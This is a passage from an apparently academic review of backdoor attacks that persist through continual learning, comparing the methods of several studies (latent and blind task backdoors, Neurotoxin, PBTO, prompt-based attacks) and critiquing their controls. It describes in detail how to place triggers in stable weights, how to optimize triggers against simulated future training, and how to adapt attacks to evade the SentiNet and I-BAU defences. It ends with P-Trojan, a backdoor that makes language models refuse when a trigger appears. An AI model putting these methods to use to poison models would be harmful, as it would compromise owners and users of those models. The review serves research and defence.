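To see when the triggers failed, Guo and colleagues used Grad-CAM, which highlights the parts of an image that most influence a prediction. They applied it to a picture of a dog, with a trigger meant to make networks trained with DGR classify it as a cat. At first the highlighted area covered the trigger. It moved to the dog's face at the second task for the clean-label pattern, at the third for the BadNets patch and at the fourth for the varying patch, and the network again classified the picture as a dog. A single picture can only illustrate the process, but the falling success rates are consistent with it.

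### How far the weights move

The first measurements used a small fully connected network on Split MNIST, trained with each of six methods. For layer i, Guo and colleagues define the movement between two consecutive tasks as

L_i = ‖Σⱼ Δᵢʲ‖₂

where Δᵢʲ is the change in the values of neuron j. They add up the layers and divide by the number of tasks. EWC scored 3.93 and A-GEM 9.52. The average was 5.46 for the methods they class as regularization (SI, EWC, XdG and LwF) and 9.21 for replay (DGR and A-GEM). The difference makes sense, since EWC and SI penalize movement directly while replay lets the weights go anywhere that keeps the old examples right. The formula as written adds the changes before taking their size, so changes in opposite directions cancel and the scores may understate the movement.

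In five of the six methods, the earlier layers changed more than the last one. With EWC, the last layer changed more. This is a problem for attacks that rely on early layers changing little, though a small network trained on digits may behave differently from a deep one trained on photographs.

The amount of change varied much more between individual neurons than between layers. Guo and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on the first task of Split CIFAR-10, picked 200 neurons with high diagonal Fisher information and 200 at random, and tracked both groups through four more tasks with A-GEM. The important neurons changed by 0.05 on average and the random ones by 0.36. The paper's appendix gives 0.30 and 0.90 for what seems to be the same experiment, so the random neurons changed roughly three to seven times as much.

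A-GEM does not take a weight's importance into account, so it cannot have singled out these neurons for protection. Guo and colleagues' explanation is that different tasks rely on different neurons. For each pair of tasks, they divided the number of neurons both tasks used by the number that at least one used. The largest overlap was 6.4%, between the fourth and fifth tasks. Small sets rarely overlap much anyway. If each task's set held 2% of the neurons, two random sets would overlap by about 1%. Still, most of the neurons that mattered to the first task were not in the later tasks' sets.

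### The blind task backdoor

The blind task backdoor adapts Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's attack through altered training code to continual learning. With the trigger added to an image x to make x*, and y* as the attacker's label, the altered loss is

ℓ_blind = L(θ(x), y) + λ L(θ(x*), y*)

Triggered images are rare, and the factor λ makes up for this by giving their errors more weight.

Each new task could undo the backdoor, so the code also limits how much the losses on earlier tasks may rise. While the network learns task i, the code minimizes ℓ_blind for that task under the condition

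ℓ̃ʲ_blind ≤ ℓʲ_blind + τ for every earlier task j

where ℓʲ_blind is the old loss on task j, ℓ̃ʲ_blind is the loss after the update, and τ is a small margin. A penalty that grows when an earlier loss goes over its limit enforces the condition.

Each limit covers clean and triggered images together, so the malicious code is itself a method for preventing forgetting, much like GEM, and it preserves the backdoor along with the owner's tasks. It has to measure losses on earlier tasks, but regularization methods keep no old data, and Guo and colleagues do not explain where the examples come from. Because the code can also replant the trigger during every task, its results are better evidence of the danger of compromised training code than of persistence.

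### The latent task backdoor

The latent task backdoor is a proper test of persistence, because the attacker controls the training of one task only and everything afterwards is clean. For that task, the loss is

ℓ_latent = L(θ(x*), y*) + max(0, L(θ(x), y) − ε)

The second term is zero when the loss on clean images is below ε, so training then optimizes only for the trigger. If ε is 0.05, a clean loss of 0.03 adds nothing and a clean loss of 0.20 adds 0.15.

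The attacker wants to put the backdoor in the most stable neurons but cannot observe which ones those are, because the model has not yet been trained on the later tasks. Guo and colleagues found that the neurons most important to the current task were largely the same as the stable ones, so their attack uses importance as a proxy for stability. The attacker calculates the diagonal Fisher information on clean images, selects the neurons with the highest scores, and trains the trigger into some of them.

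If the owner later uses elastic weight consolidation (EWC), the backdoor is likely to persist, because EWC strongly protects weights that a trigger shares with clean features. The disadvantage for the attacker is that the trigger has to share weights with the task the owner cares about most.

### Results with six methods

Guo and colleagues tested both attacks with six methods, two networks and three datasets, poisoning the first task with a small fixed patch. The table gives their results for ResNet-18 on Split CIFAR-10.

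| Method | Accuracy without attack | Latent: ASR | Latent: accuracy | Blind: ASR | Blind: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SI | 81% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 80% |
| EWC | 86% | 90% | 82% | 95% | 82% |
| XdG | 86% | 82% | 78% | 89% | 81% |
| LwF | 88% | 90% | 83% | 95% | 84% |
| DGR | 64% | 89% | 63% | 94% | 59% |
| A-GEM | 91% | 93% | 88% | 92% | 88% |

Across all 36 combinations, the attack success rate ranged from 82% to 95% for the latent attack and from 85% to 99% for the blind attack. These seem to be averages over the tasks rather than final values.

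The latent attack lowered clean accuracy by about four percentage points on average, and sometimes by far more. In the smaller of the two networks, a convolutional one, accuracy with EWC fell from 90% to 80% on Permuted MNIST and from 100% to 91% on Split MNIST. An owner who expects a nearly perfect score on pairs of digits would notice the drop on Split MNIST. The blind attack left accuracy at 98% in the same test.

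The latent attack also worked when the attacker controlled a later task instead of the first. With EWC and A-GEM on the two MNIST benchmarks, its ASR dropped by less than two percentage points per task on average.

The best evidence that placement matters is a comparison Guo and colleagues ran on Split CIFAR-10 with A-GEM, using twenty random seeds. The loss on triggered images stayed low through all five tasks when they put the trigger in important neurons, but rose sharply from the second task onwards when they put it in random ones. The random neurons were both less important and less stable, so the comparison does not show which property makes the backdoor persist. Testing neurons that were stable but unimportant would have separated the two effects.

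### A ballplayer's name and an orange ball

Guo and colleagues also tried the latent attack on text. They used BERT, a pre-trained language model, to sort newsgroup posts into twenty topics, which were learned two at a time with XdG. The trigger was a baseball player's name at the end of a hockey post, and the attacker's label was baseball. The ASR averaged 93.4% over the ten tasks and was lowest after the last task, at 85%.

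Part of this success may not come from the backdoor. A baseball player's name is real evidence that a post is about baseball, so a clean model might also change its answer for some posts. Guo and colleagues do not report how often it would.

The physical trigger was an orange ball. Networks that had learned to associate the ball with "cat" were tested on photographs of 200 scenes, each containing the ball and an object from one of the CIFAR-10 classes. The ASR was 86% with LwF and 82% with DGR, 4.0 and 7.6 percentage points lower than with the fixed patch. The paper attributes part of the drop to the ball's varying size and position in the photographs. With a digital patch of random colours in a random place, the ASR fell by 5 points with LwF and 2 with DGR.

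### Two defences, and an attack fitted to each

SentiNet uses Grad-CAM to find the region of an image that controls the prediction. It then pastes that region onto other images, and if they all receive the same label, the region probably contains a trigger. The latent backdoor should be easy for SentiNet to detect, since the highlighted area in Guo and colleagues' attention maps stayed on the patch through all five tasks.

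They therefore added a loss term to the attack before testing it. The term penalizes the network when its attention map for a triggered image is stronger than the map for the clean image, which draws the highlighted area away from the patch. With this term, SentiNet lowered the ASR only from 90% to 89.5%, and accuracy fell from 83% to 81%.

I-BAU searches for small changes to the input that set off a backdoor and retrains the model to resist them. Guo and colleagues prepared for this defense by running such a search with Neural Cleanse and training the network to correctly classify images containing the recovered pattern. This left less for I-BAU to repair, and it lowered the attack success rate from 90% to 88% and accuracy from 83% to 79%.

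Guo and colleagues were right to test each defence against an attacker who knows about it, but they give no results for the unmodified attack. There is therefore no evidence that stable neurons help a backdoor escape detection, since the extra loss terms may account for the whole effect. Both tests used only LwF on Split CIFAR-10, and no version of the attack was tested against both defences at once.

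### Weights that honest updates leave alone

The idea of choosing weights for their stability comes from earlier work on federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model on their own data and a server averages their updates. An attacker who controls a few devices can plant a backdoor, but it usually fades once those devices stop taking part.

*Neurotoxin* (Zhang, Panda and colleagues, 2022) explains that a backdoor fades when it depends on weights that the honest devices also use, because their updates can overwrite those weights in any round. A small number of weights account for most of the size of an honest update, so the attacker finds the weights that changed most in the previous round's update and leaves them out of the poisoned one.

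A backdoor's lifespan is measured here as the number of rounds until it works less than half the time. In a model that predicts the next word in Reddit comments, placing the backdoor in the weights that change least raised its lifespan from 11 rounds to 67. In most tests, the backdoor lasted two to five times as long. The gain was largest for the hardest triggers. For example, a backdoor set off by a single common word lasted 122 rounds instead of 32.

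In *PerDoor*, Alam, Sarkar and Maniatakos (2022) have the attacker change only weights that have varied little over past rounds and that also contribute least to accuracy on the main task. On CIFAR-10, their backdoors lasted 10.5 times as long as ordinary ones on average. The attack also computes a separate trigger for each image, so the choice of weights may not account for the whole gain.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, doubt that choosing which weights to change is enough to make a backdoor last. They argue that a fixed trigger still ties the backdoor to the main task, so updates from honest clients dilute it. They instead optimize the trigger so that adding it to an image changes the network's output as much as possible.

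### Important and protected, or unused and untouched

PerDoor avoids the weights that matter most to the model's task, while the latent task backdoor uses them, yet both attacks are supposed to make a backdoor last. Both can work because, in the balance described earlier for EWC, a backdoor weight barely moves if the pull of the new training, a, is small or if the strength of the anchor, λF, is large. Neurotoxin and PerDoor choose weights with a small a, and a latent backdoor in a model trained with EWC benefits from a large λF.

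In federated learning, every round trains the same task. Honest devices keep adjusting the weights that matter to that task, and ordinary averaging does nothing to hold those weights in place, so an attacker does better to put a backdoor in weights the task doesn't use. In continual learning, the next task is different, so a weight that was important to the first task may be of little use to the second, and a regularization method may also hold it in place.

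A-GEM does not anchor individual weights, so the important neurons that Guo and colleagues followed must have changed little mainly because later tasks hardly used them. High Fisher scores on the first task helped to locate these neurons but did not keep them stable.

If that is right, the latent attack should do worse when classifying later data requires the same features as the first task. For example, an owner who fine-tunes a digit classifier on slightly rotated digits will keep adjusting the weights that the attack selects. Guo and colleagues did not test this kind of drift.

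Random noise on all weights does relatively more harm to a backdoor in weights that otherwise hardly change. When Zhang and colleagues added a little noise, the lifespan of an ordinary backdoor fell from 17 rounds to 13, while that of Neurotoxin, which targets such weights, fell from 70 to 41. A model's owner can also prune unused neurons with little loss of accuracy, but important neurons are much harder to remove or disturb without reducing it.

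### Equal success despite unequal movement

The latent attack did about as well under replay as under regularization, even though the weights moved about 70% further under replay. In the convolutional network, its ASR averaged 90.6% under regularization and 90.7% under replay. In ResNet-18, the averages were 90.8% and 89.4%. This suggests that the general movement of weights does not erase backdoors.

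This is consistent with Guo and colleagues' theory, which concerns the selected neurons, not the average one. But the comparison is uneven, because under replay they also spread the backdoor over a larger share of the important neurons to compensate for the greater movement. Replay may also have helped the backdoor if the stored or generated images contained the trigger, but Guo and colleagues do not report whether the images did.

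The methods against forgetting may also have contributed little to the backdoor's persistence. With DGR on Permuted MNIST, clean accuracy even without an attack was 22% in the convolutional network and 37% in ResNet-18, far below the 92.5% that van de Ven and Tolias obtained with DGR in the task-incremental setting. DGR had failed to preserve the digits, yet the latent backdoor had an ASR of 91% in both networks. A badly damaged network might give the attacker's label to many images without a trigger, and Guo and colleagues do not report how many. If that does not explain the high ASR, the backdoor survived even though the network forgot most of what it had learned.

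All six learners use a method to reduce forgetting, so the obvious control, a network without one, is missing. The experiments therefore show that a carefully placed backdoor survives when these methods are used, but cannot show that the methods are why it survives.

### Which images count in a later task

Guo and colleagues don't say which images they used to measure the attack success rate after later tasks. They may have used triggered images from the first task, which is the usual test of persistence, or triggered images from each new task, which would test whether the backdoor spreads.

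Some details favour the first reading. The model can misclassify hockey posts as baseball posts only where both topics are possible answers, and the attention maps show the same dog after every task. But Guo and colleagues also write that the attack backdoors future tasks trained on clean data. The image classes do not show which reading is right. Guo and colleagues describe the first task of Split CIFAR-10 as aeroplanes and cars in one experiment, but in another the ball makes the model classify birds, cars and dogs from the first task as cats.

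The difference matters most for XdG, which gives each task its own subnetwork. If the ASR of 82% was measured on images from the first task, isolating that task's subnetwork should produce this result. If it was measured on images from later tasks, it contradicts both the prediction for XdG and Zhong and colleagues' finding that a trigger spread much less with XdG than with other learners.

### Repetitions by other groups

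The latent attack did less well when other researchers rebuilt it to compare it with their own methods. Lin and colleagues tested it on Split CIFAR-10 with five learners that store old examples. They measured ASR after the last task, averaging over the test images of all tasks.

| Learner | BadNets patch | Latent task backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| DER | 13% | 9% |
| DER++ | 34% | 16% |
| ER-ACE | 52% | 25% |
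| GEM | 47% | 18% |
| A-GEM | 14% | 20% |

The latent backdoor did worse than the plain patch in four of the five, and on CIFAR-100 the order was mixed. But these figures are weak evidence against the attack. Lin and colleagues froze a large pre-trained network and trained only what lay on top of it, so the attack could not use most of the neurons it would normally choose from. They also trained for only one pass through the data and, as with their BadNets results, ran each experiment once and poisoned every task.

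Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran a closer test in *BadGCL*, adapting the latent attack to networks that classify the nodes of a graph, such as papers linked by citations. The attacker acts only during the first task, which rules out the blind version, and at least 19 clean tasks follow. In the task-incremental setting, the latent backdoor ended with an ASR between 78% and 85%. Eight ordinary graph triggers ended between 47% and 69%, not far from the 50% expected from guessing between two classes.

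In the class-incremental setting, the latent backdoor lost its advantage, with a final ASR between 3% and 6%, about the same as for the ordinary triggers. This does not contradict Guo and colleagues, whose tests were task-incremental, and later measurements found that important neurons are not stable in class-incremental learning. The low ASR may also be due partly to poor tuning, not just fading. Li and colleagues were presenting a rival attack and had no particular reason to tune this one well. In one of the class-incremental tests in *BadGCL*, their adapted version also cut clean accuracy from 78% to 39%, far more damage than the original attack caused.

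### Why plain triggers faded here and spread elsewhere

Zhong and colleagues found that a plain checkerboard trigger planted in the first task still worked after nine clean tasks, and that it worked on the other tasks too. In Guo and colleagues' tests, plain triggers failed after one to three clean tasks. The two groups tested several of the same learners, but almost everything else about their studies differed.

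The two studies' results probably differ mainly because of the tasks. Zhong and colleagues got their strongest results on Permuted MNIST, while Guo and colleagues tested plain triggers on Split CIFAR-10. When Zhong and colleagues tried Split CIFAR-10, their attack weakened too, so the studies agree on the benchmark they share.

Zhong and colleagues suspected that the trigger faded on photographs because the learners forgot everything about them. Guo and colleagues' results make this less convincing. Under LwF, average clean accuracy stayed between 81% and 86% while the plain triggers lost their effect, so a network can lose a backdoor and still keep most of its clean accuracy. The choice of network may be part of the cause, since in earlier fine-tuning experiments, backdoors planted during an update disappeared from ResNet-18 at the next clean update but lasted longer in two other networks.

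The two benchmarks also differ in whether later tasks keep training the outputs for earlier labels. In the domain-incremental version of Permuted MNIST, the attacker's label, 0, is the correct answer for a tenth of the images in each new task, so the network continues to train on it. In task-incremental Split CIFAR-10, the outputs for the first task are normally not trained while the network learns the other tasks. The layers below them change, but these outputs are not adjusted to match.

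Finally, the studies measure success differently. Zhong and colleagues' attack is untargeted, so any wrong label counts as a success, whereas Guo and colleagues' is targeted, so only the attacker's label counts. Suppose a weakened trigger makes a ten-class network give the attacker's label for 45% of images, another wrong label for 35%, and the right one for 20%. The success rate is 80% by the untargeted measure and 45% by the targeted one. The untargeted measure could therefore make a fading backdoor look intact on Permuted MNIST. The two measures agree when a task has only two classes, because the only wrong label is the attacker's, so this difference cannot explain why plain triggers failed on Split CIFAR-10.

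Testing a plain patch trigger on Permuted MNIST and measuring how often the network gives the attacker's label would do much to resolve the disagreement. Guo and colleagues ran their own attacks on that benchmark but compared them with plain triggers only on Split CIFAR-10, and Zhong and colleagues reported only accuracy.

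## Triggers optimized against simulated future training

To plant a latent task backdoor, the attacker must control the training procedure for one task and choose which weights to change. An attacker who only supplies data cannot do that, but can still choose the trigger. In two attacks on class-incremental learners, the attacker trains a surrogate for the victim's model on a series of tasks and searches for a trigger that works on the surrogate at many points in its training. If the victim's model changes in a similar way, the trigger should keep working on it.

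### Small prompts for a frozen model

*Attack on Prompt* (Nguyen, Tran and Ho, 2025) presents an attack designed for prompt-based continual learning. A prompt-based learner starts from a large image model pretrained on a broad collection of photographs and keeps that model's weights frozen. It learns only a classifier on top and a set of prompts, which are short lists of vectors that enter the model along with the image and steer its output.

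The original method, L2P, keeps a pool of prompts, each with its own key. The frozen model first processes the image without any prompt, which gives a summary vector q(x). L2P compares q(x) with all the keys and uses the few prompts whose keys are most similar. Training minimizes

L(φ(f(x; P)), y) + λ Σ d(q(x), kᵢ)

where f is the frozen model, P the prompts, φ the classifier, and d the distance between the summary vector and a selected key kᵢ. The first term is the usual classification loss. The second pulls the selected keys towards the images that use them, so similar images come to share prompts.

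These learners forget little and store no old images, which suits an owner who gathers private data from several suppliers and may not keep it. Nguyen and colleagues' attacker is a supplier who provides the images of a single class, sees nobody else's data, does not know which learner the owner uses, and cannot use false labels. The attacker adds a faint pattern to at most 25 of these images. The aim is for the model to assign any image with that pattern to the attacker's class, including images of classes it has yet to learn.

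### Three problems for the supplier

The trigger has to work on images the attacker has never seen. Nguyen and colleagues' attacker trains the surrogate on a public dataset and the images of the attacker's own class. They argue that the public images need not resemble the victim's, because a prompt maps what the frozen model already recognizes to the labels of the new task. The trigger only has to activate the wrong mapping. In one of the learners they attacked, images with the trigger were consistently closest to the key of one prompt, and clean images were less similar to that key than to any other.

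This may also help explain why the backdoor lasts. If clean images rarely select the prompt that the trigger selects, later training rarely changes that prompt. The prompt would then resemble the weights that Neurotoxin targets in federated learning, which honest updates barely change. Nguyen and colleagues did not measure how much the prompt changed.

The trigger must also survive later updates. The attacker splits the public dataset in two and proceeds in four steps:

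1. Train the surrogate's prompts on the first part and on the attacker's class.
2. Hold the surrogate fixed and adjust the trigger δ until the surrogate assigns images with the trigger to the attacker's class c, by minimizing Σ L(φ(f(x + δ; P)), c) over the attacker's own images.
3. Train the surrogate further on the second part, as the victim would train on a new task.
4. Alternate between the two, training the surrogate a little more and then readjusting the trigger, for several rounds.

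The last step exposes the trigger to a model that keeps changing. The attacker then adds the finished trigger to the 25 images and hands over the data.

The third problem is that a trigger optimized in this way may become adversarial noise, a pattern that makes even a never-poisoned model give the wrong answer. Nguyen and colleagues found that their early triggers did this, and they blamed the loss function. The usual loss, softmax with cross-entropy, depends on how far the target class's score exceeds the others. Suppose the surrogate gives one of the attacker's images a score of 3 for the attacker's class and 2 for the next-highest class. Softmax gives the attacker's class a probability of 73%, so the loss gradient still pushes its score up with a magnitude of 0.27. Optimization therefore keeps widening the lead, and a trigger that adds a large enough lead will also overturn the correct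 answer on images of other classes.

Nguyen and colleagues replaced this loss with binary cross-entropy, which passes each score s through a sigmoid function σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)) and treats each class separately. When the target's score is 3, the push on it is 1 − σ(3), or about 0.05, whatever the rival's score is. The push fades once the target's score is high, even if other classes score nearly as high.

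That explanation covers only the target class's score. Under Nguyen and colleagues' formula, the new loss still pushes down the scores of the other classes, and they acknowledge that some competition between classes remains necessary. The case for the new loss therefore rests on their measurements of how the triggers affect clean models.

### Success over five, ten and twenty tasks

Nguyen and colleagues tested six learners on ImageNet-R, a set of drawings, sculptures and other renditions of objects in 200 classes, split into 5, 10 or 20 tasks. The attacker's class was in the first task, and the 25 poisoned images made up 0.1% of the data. The attack success rate (ASR) is averaged over images from all the tasks, so it measures both whether the backdoor lasted and whether it worked on classes learned later.

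| Learner | How it uses prompts | ASR, 5 tasks | ASR, 10 tasks | ASR, 20 tasks | Clean accuracy, 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2P | Selects a few from a pool | 99.8% | 99.6% | 98.2% | 60.5% |
| L2P-PGP | As L2P, with updates restricted to reduce forgetting | 99.3% | 99.4% | 98.8% | 60.7% |
| DualPrompt | Some shared by all tasks, some for each task | 99.6% | 99.3% | 96.2% | 66.0% |
| DualPrompt-PGP | As DualPrompt, with restricted updates | 99.8% | 99.2% | 97.0% | 66.3% |
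| HiDe-Prompt | Splits the learning problem into levels | 98.7% | 94.7% | 93.8% | 70.9% |
| CODA-Prompt | Blends all the prompts, with weights | 98.2% | 96.6% | 71.3% | 70.9% |

The attack lowered clean accuracy by at most about one percentage point. This is a much smaller drop than the latent task backdoor caused, as one would expect when the attacker changes 25 images and nothing else.

CODA-Prompt lost much more of the backdoor than the others over 20 tasks, although its clean accuracy was among the highest. Nguyen and colleagues point out that it uses every prompt for every image, so the clean prompts still influence the result when the trigger is present. For the same reason, training on clean images can alter every prompt, including those the backdoor depends on. Either effect would lower the ASR, and the experiment cannot separate their contributions.

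The backdoor also worked on images from tasks learned before the attacker's. With ten tasks, the ASR on L2P was 99.6% when the attacker's class was in the first or fourth task and 99.9% when it was in the tenth. In the tenth task, the trigger didn't have to survive later training, but it had to work on images from the nine tasks the model had already learned. Zhong and colleagues' checkerboard trigger worked poorly on earlier tasks. This may be easier with a prompt-based learner because all tasks share the same frozen features, so a trigger can pull an old image towards the same prompt as a new one.

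The surrogate dataset made little difference. Nguyen and colleagues also attacked learners trained in five tasks on CUB200, a collection of bird photographs. The ASR was at least 99.9% whether the surrogate had trained on TinyImageNet or on CIFAR-100, which has no bird classes. This is good evidence that the attacker does not need images similar to the learner's.

The evidence that the attack works without knowledge of the victim's model is weaker. Five of the six learners used the same kind of frozen model as the surrogate, trained on the same photographs. Nearly all of a prompt-based learner's weights are in that frozen model, so the attacker's simulation of future training closely resembled the real training. The sixth learner, HiDe-Prompt, used a model with different pre-training, and the ASR was still between 94% and 99%. There is no comparable result for a network that trains all of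 its weights.

### What the comparisons isolate

Nguyen and colleagues used the bird photographs to compare their attack with Narcissus, an earlier method that also optimizes a trigger on a surrogate but holds the surrogate fixed. Narcissus did about as well after the first task, but its ASR then fell sharply, ending between 10% and 58% depending on the learner and the surrogate dataset.

The comparison suggests that simulating future training helps, but Narcissus lacks both the changing surrogate and the new loss, so the gain could come from either. Nguyen and colleagues also tried changing the surrogate for 5, 10 and 20 rounds, and more rounds did not consistently raise the ASR. Testing the new loss without any such rounds would have isolated the benefit of the simulation.

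Part of Narcissus's decline may not be forgetting either. ASR is measured after each task on images from all tasks so far, so it also falls if the trigger still works on the first task's images but fails on images of newer classes.

### Shallow layers instead of important neurons

The second attack, PBTO, targets class-incremental learning in general. It comes from *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Class-Incremental Learning via Structural Invariant Anchoring* (ICML 2026). The paper begins by criticizing the strongest earlier attack for assuming that the neurons most important to a task stay stable while the network learns other tasks, which is not true in class-incremental learning.

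Guo and colleagues' attack failed on graphs in the class-incremental setting, possibly because a network that must tell old classes from new ones may have to change the features it used to identify the old ones.

The PBTO study found that class-incremental models keep the knowledge of earlier tasks in their shallow layers, the ones nearest the input, in "structurally invariant subspaces". Guo and colleagues found that the early layers of a small digit network usually changed more than the last one. Both findings could be true, though they seem to conflict, because a layer's weights can change a great deal without changing its response to a particular pattern. Suppose a neuron has weights (1, 2) on two inputs, and a trigger adds 1 to the first input only. If training changes the weights to (1, 7), the trigger still adds exactly 1 to the neuron's output. In general, a change ΔW to a layer's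 weights leaves its response to a pattern δ the same whenever ΔW δ = 0. An invariant subspace is a set of such directions δ.

PBTO trains a surrogate on substitute tasks and records its parameters along the way. It then looks for a single trigger that makes the surrogate give the target label at every recorded point. If the recorded parameters are θ₁ to θ_S, one can write this aim as minimizing

Σ_s E[L(f(x + δ; θ_s), y*)]

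over the trigger δ. The attack also anchors the trigger's internal representation in the shallow layers. The attacker then hides a small number of altered examples in the victim's early training data.

A trigger optimized for one state of the model may fail at the next, so the attacker benefits from optimizing over the whole training path. Suppose that one trigger succeeds on 100%, 60% and 20% of images at three successive states, and another succeeds on 80% at each. An attacker who optimizes on the first state alone would choose the first trigger, although its average is 60% and the other's is 80%. PBTO's objective includes every state on the path. Nguyen and colleagues' method adjusts the trigger to one state at a time as the surrogate changes, so the trigger could in principle lose some of its effect on earlier states.

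PBTO kept a high final ASR on every benchmark in the study, while representative earlier attacks lost much of theirs. The study calls PBTO the first persistent and targeted backdoor attack in class-incremental learning. This is true only if one excludes learners whose main network is frozen, because Nguyen and colleagues' targeted class-incremental attack appeared a year earlier.

Gao and Liu's *Red Alarm* (Neural Networks, 2025) gives the attacker more power. *Amnesia*, a study of attacks on replay by Sharshar, Kumar and Guizani (2026), describes it as a controllable backdoor that works in class-incremental learning against both regularization and replay methods. According to Lin and colleagues, it uses "anchor features" to cope with label shift, presumably the change in the label set as new classes arrive. Li and colleagues note in *BadGCL* that the attacker in *Red Alarm* may intervene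 repeatedly across tasks. A high ASR at the end of training is therefore poor evidence of persistence, for the same reason as with the blind task backdoor.

### When a lasting trigger is not a backdoor

A universal adversarial pattern is a single pattern that makes a normally trained model misclassify almost any image. It exploits features that the model learned from clean data, so it works without any poisoning. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov define a backdoor as a second task that the model has learned. The two can look identical in the model's outputs, since in both cases a fixed pattern produces the attacker's label.

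PBTO optimizes its trigger against simulated future models, but the surrogate finishes training before the search for the trigger begins, so the trigger is never in its training data. Any pattern that produces the target label at every point on the surrogate's path is therefore a universal adversarial pattern for the surrogate. If the pattern transfers to the victim, it will work without any poison and look like a very persistent backdoor. Anchoring the trigger in shallow layers could make this transfer more likely, because the early layers of separately trained image networks tend to compute similar features, such as edges and patches of colour.

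*BadGCL* raises the same issue for graphs. Its attacker trains a clean reference model on the first task, freezes it, and designs the trigger using a loss that includes a term for success on that model. The attack also needs poisoned training, but some of the trigger's effect doesn't depend on what the victim model retains from that training.

Adversarial examples, which don't need a backdoor in the model, can also be made to survive updates. Liu, Liu and colleagues found in *Improving Sustainability of Adversarial Examples in Class-Incremental Learning* that ordinary adversarial examples often fail after a class-incremental update because the new data differ so much from the old. They then designed examples that last longer, partly by stabilizing the features that make an altered image look like the target class to the model. After updates that multiplied the number of classes by nine, their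 method outperformed earlier ones by 31% on average.

The difference matters to the owner because removing the poisoned images and retraining from scratch gets rid of a backdoor but not an adversarial pattern. Nguyen and colleagues wanted a true backdoor because standard defences against adversarial noise could weaken an adversarial pattern. The difference also matters for the study of forgetting, since testing a trigger that exploits features learned from clean data reveals little about whether a network retains what an attacker trained into it.

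### The same trigger on a never-poisoned model

The most direct test is to train a second model on the same tasks in the same order, without the poisoned images, and apply the same trigger to it. Nguyen and colleagues did this for both of their loss functions. The table gives the share of triggered images that these unpoisoned models assigned to the attacker's class, and the share for which that class was among the five highest-scoring.

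| Learner and number of tasks | Softmax loss: first place | Softmax loss: top five | Binary loss: first place | Binary loss: top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2P, 10 | 74% | 97% | 0% | 0% |
| DualPrompt, 5 | 34% | 93% | 0% | 0.7% |
| DualPrompt, 10 | 43% | 97% | 0% | 0.1% |
| DualPrompt, 20 | 97% | 99.6% | 0% | 2.7% |

With the softmax loss, the trigger for DualPrompt on 20 tasks worked on 97% of images in an unpoisoned model. An experimenter who tested only the poisoned model would have reported an extremely durable backdoor. With the binary loss, the trigger for the same learner worked on 96% of images after poisoning and 0% without it, so the poisoned images caused essentially all of the effect.

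The top-five figures also rule out the possibility that the trigger alone helps the attacker a good deal without making the target the top prediction. ASR would miss this because it counts only whether the target comes first. For example, if the target's score is 6 points below the correct class's and the trigger alone raises it by 5, the ASR on a clean model is zero, but the poison has to add only a little more than one point. If the triggers had this effect, the target would often rank near the top on a clean model. With 200 classes, a given class would be among the top five for 2.5% of images by chance, and the triggers made with the binary loss did no better than about that.

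A second test is to vary the number of poisoned images, since an adversarial pattern should work equally well with any number. In the longer version of the paper, Nguyen and colleagues did this for L2P on ten tasks. The ASR was zero with no poisoned images, 92% with five and 99.6% with 25, so the trigger clearly depends on what the model learned from the attacker's data. They also reset the classifier's weights and retrained on stored clean images from all tasks, which brought the ASR to zero. If the trigger had worked only through the frozen model's ordinary features, a new classifier would probably have remained vulnerable.

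The trigger has to be equally strong in every test. Nguyen and colleagues limit the pattern to about 6% of the brightness range in the poisoned images but make it three times as strong when they attack the finished model. An adversarial pattern generally works better when it is stronger, so a control with the fainter version would make a trigger look more like a true backdoor than it is. A random pattern of the same strength, like the random patches that Jiang and colleagues used, would show how much damage the distortion alone causes.

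One could separate the two effects more clearly by optimizing a trigger for one class and planting it in training images of another. A model with a backdoor should predict the label it saw with the trigger during training, while a trigger that acts as an adversarial pattern should still produce the class it was optimized for. Nguyen and colleagues did not try this.

The persistence ratio can include the same control. Let A be the ASR in the poisoned model and C the ASR of the same trigger in its never-poisoned twin, both measured when the attacker plants the backdoor and again after later training. The corrected ratio is

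(A_after − C_after) / (A_planted − C_planted)

Suppose that a trigger works on 95% of images at first and on 90% after ten clean tasks. The ordinary ratio is 0.95, which suggests that the backdoor has hardly faded. But if the trigger's success rate on the clean twin rises from 40% to 85% over the same tasks, the corrected ratio is 5/55, or 0.09, and most of the backdoor has gone. The twin has to go through every update as well, because a clean model's sensitivity to a pattern can change as it learns. For a small patch in the corner, C is usually close to chance, so the correction changes little. For a trigger that an attacker has optimized on clean models, a high final ASR without this control doesn't show whether the victim model retains any of the backdoor.

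## Large language models fine-tuned on one task after another

P-Trojan, an attack on language models by Cui and colleagues, also optimizes its trigger to survive later training, but without simulating that training. The attacker looks for a trigger whose backdoor pulls the model in much the same direction as an ordinary task does, so users who keep training the model on that task should unknowingly strengthen the backdoor.

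### A released model and two rounds of fine-tuning

The attacker plants the backdoor in an open model, publishes it and has no influence afterwards. Users then fine-tune the model twice on clean data. The first round uses SST-2, a set of film reviews labelled positive or negative, the same task the attacker poisoned. Cui and colleagues call this round a cleanup and treat it as the worst case for the attacker. The second round uses two unrelated tasks, mathematical word problems (GSM8K) and short programming problems (MBPP).

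The experiments used two Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights, and a LLaMA3.2 model with 1 billion. The trigger was a string of 3 to 15 tokens (words or fragments of words) at the end of a prompt, and it made the model refuse to answer. The poison ratio was 40%, which is very high, but an attacker who trains the model privately doesn't have to hide the data.

Cui and colleagues compared P-Trojan with three other attacks. BadNet uses a fixed string of rare tokens. BadNet-CE searches for the tokens that make the refusal most likely and then poisons the model with them. BadEdit changes the weights directly, without training on poisoned data.

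### How clean training can reinforce a backdoor

Let L_c be the loss on clean reviews and L_b the loss on triggered reviews, where the correct output is the refusal. G_c and G_b are the gradients of these losses with respect to the token embeddings, the lists of numbers that the model's last layer produces for each token. Cui and colleagues measure alignment by the cosine of the angle between the two gradients:

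cos = (G_b · G_c) / (‖G_b‖ ‖G_c‖)

The cosine is 1 if the gradients point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. When it is positive, small training steps on clean data should strengthen the backdoor, as in the bound from *BadCLIP++*. P-Trojan searches for the trigger with the highest cosine by swapping tokens and keeping the swaps that raise it. The attacker then poisons the model with that trigger in the usual way.

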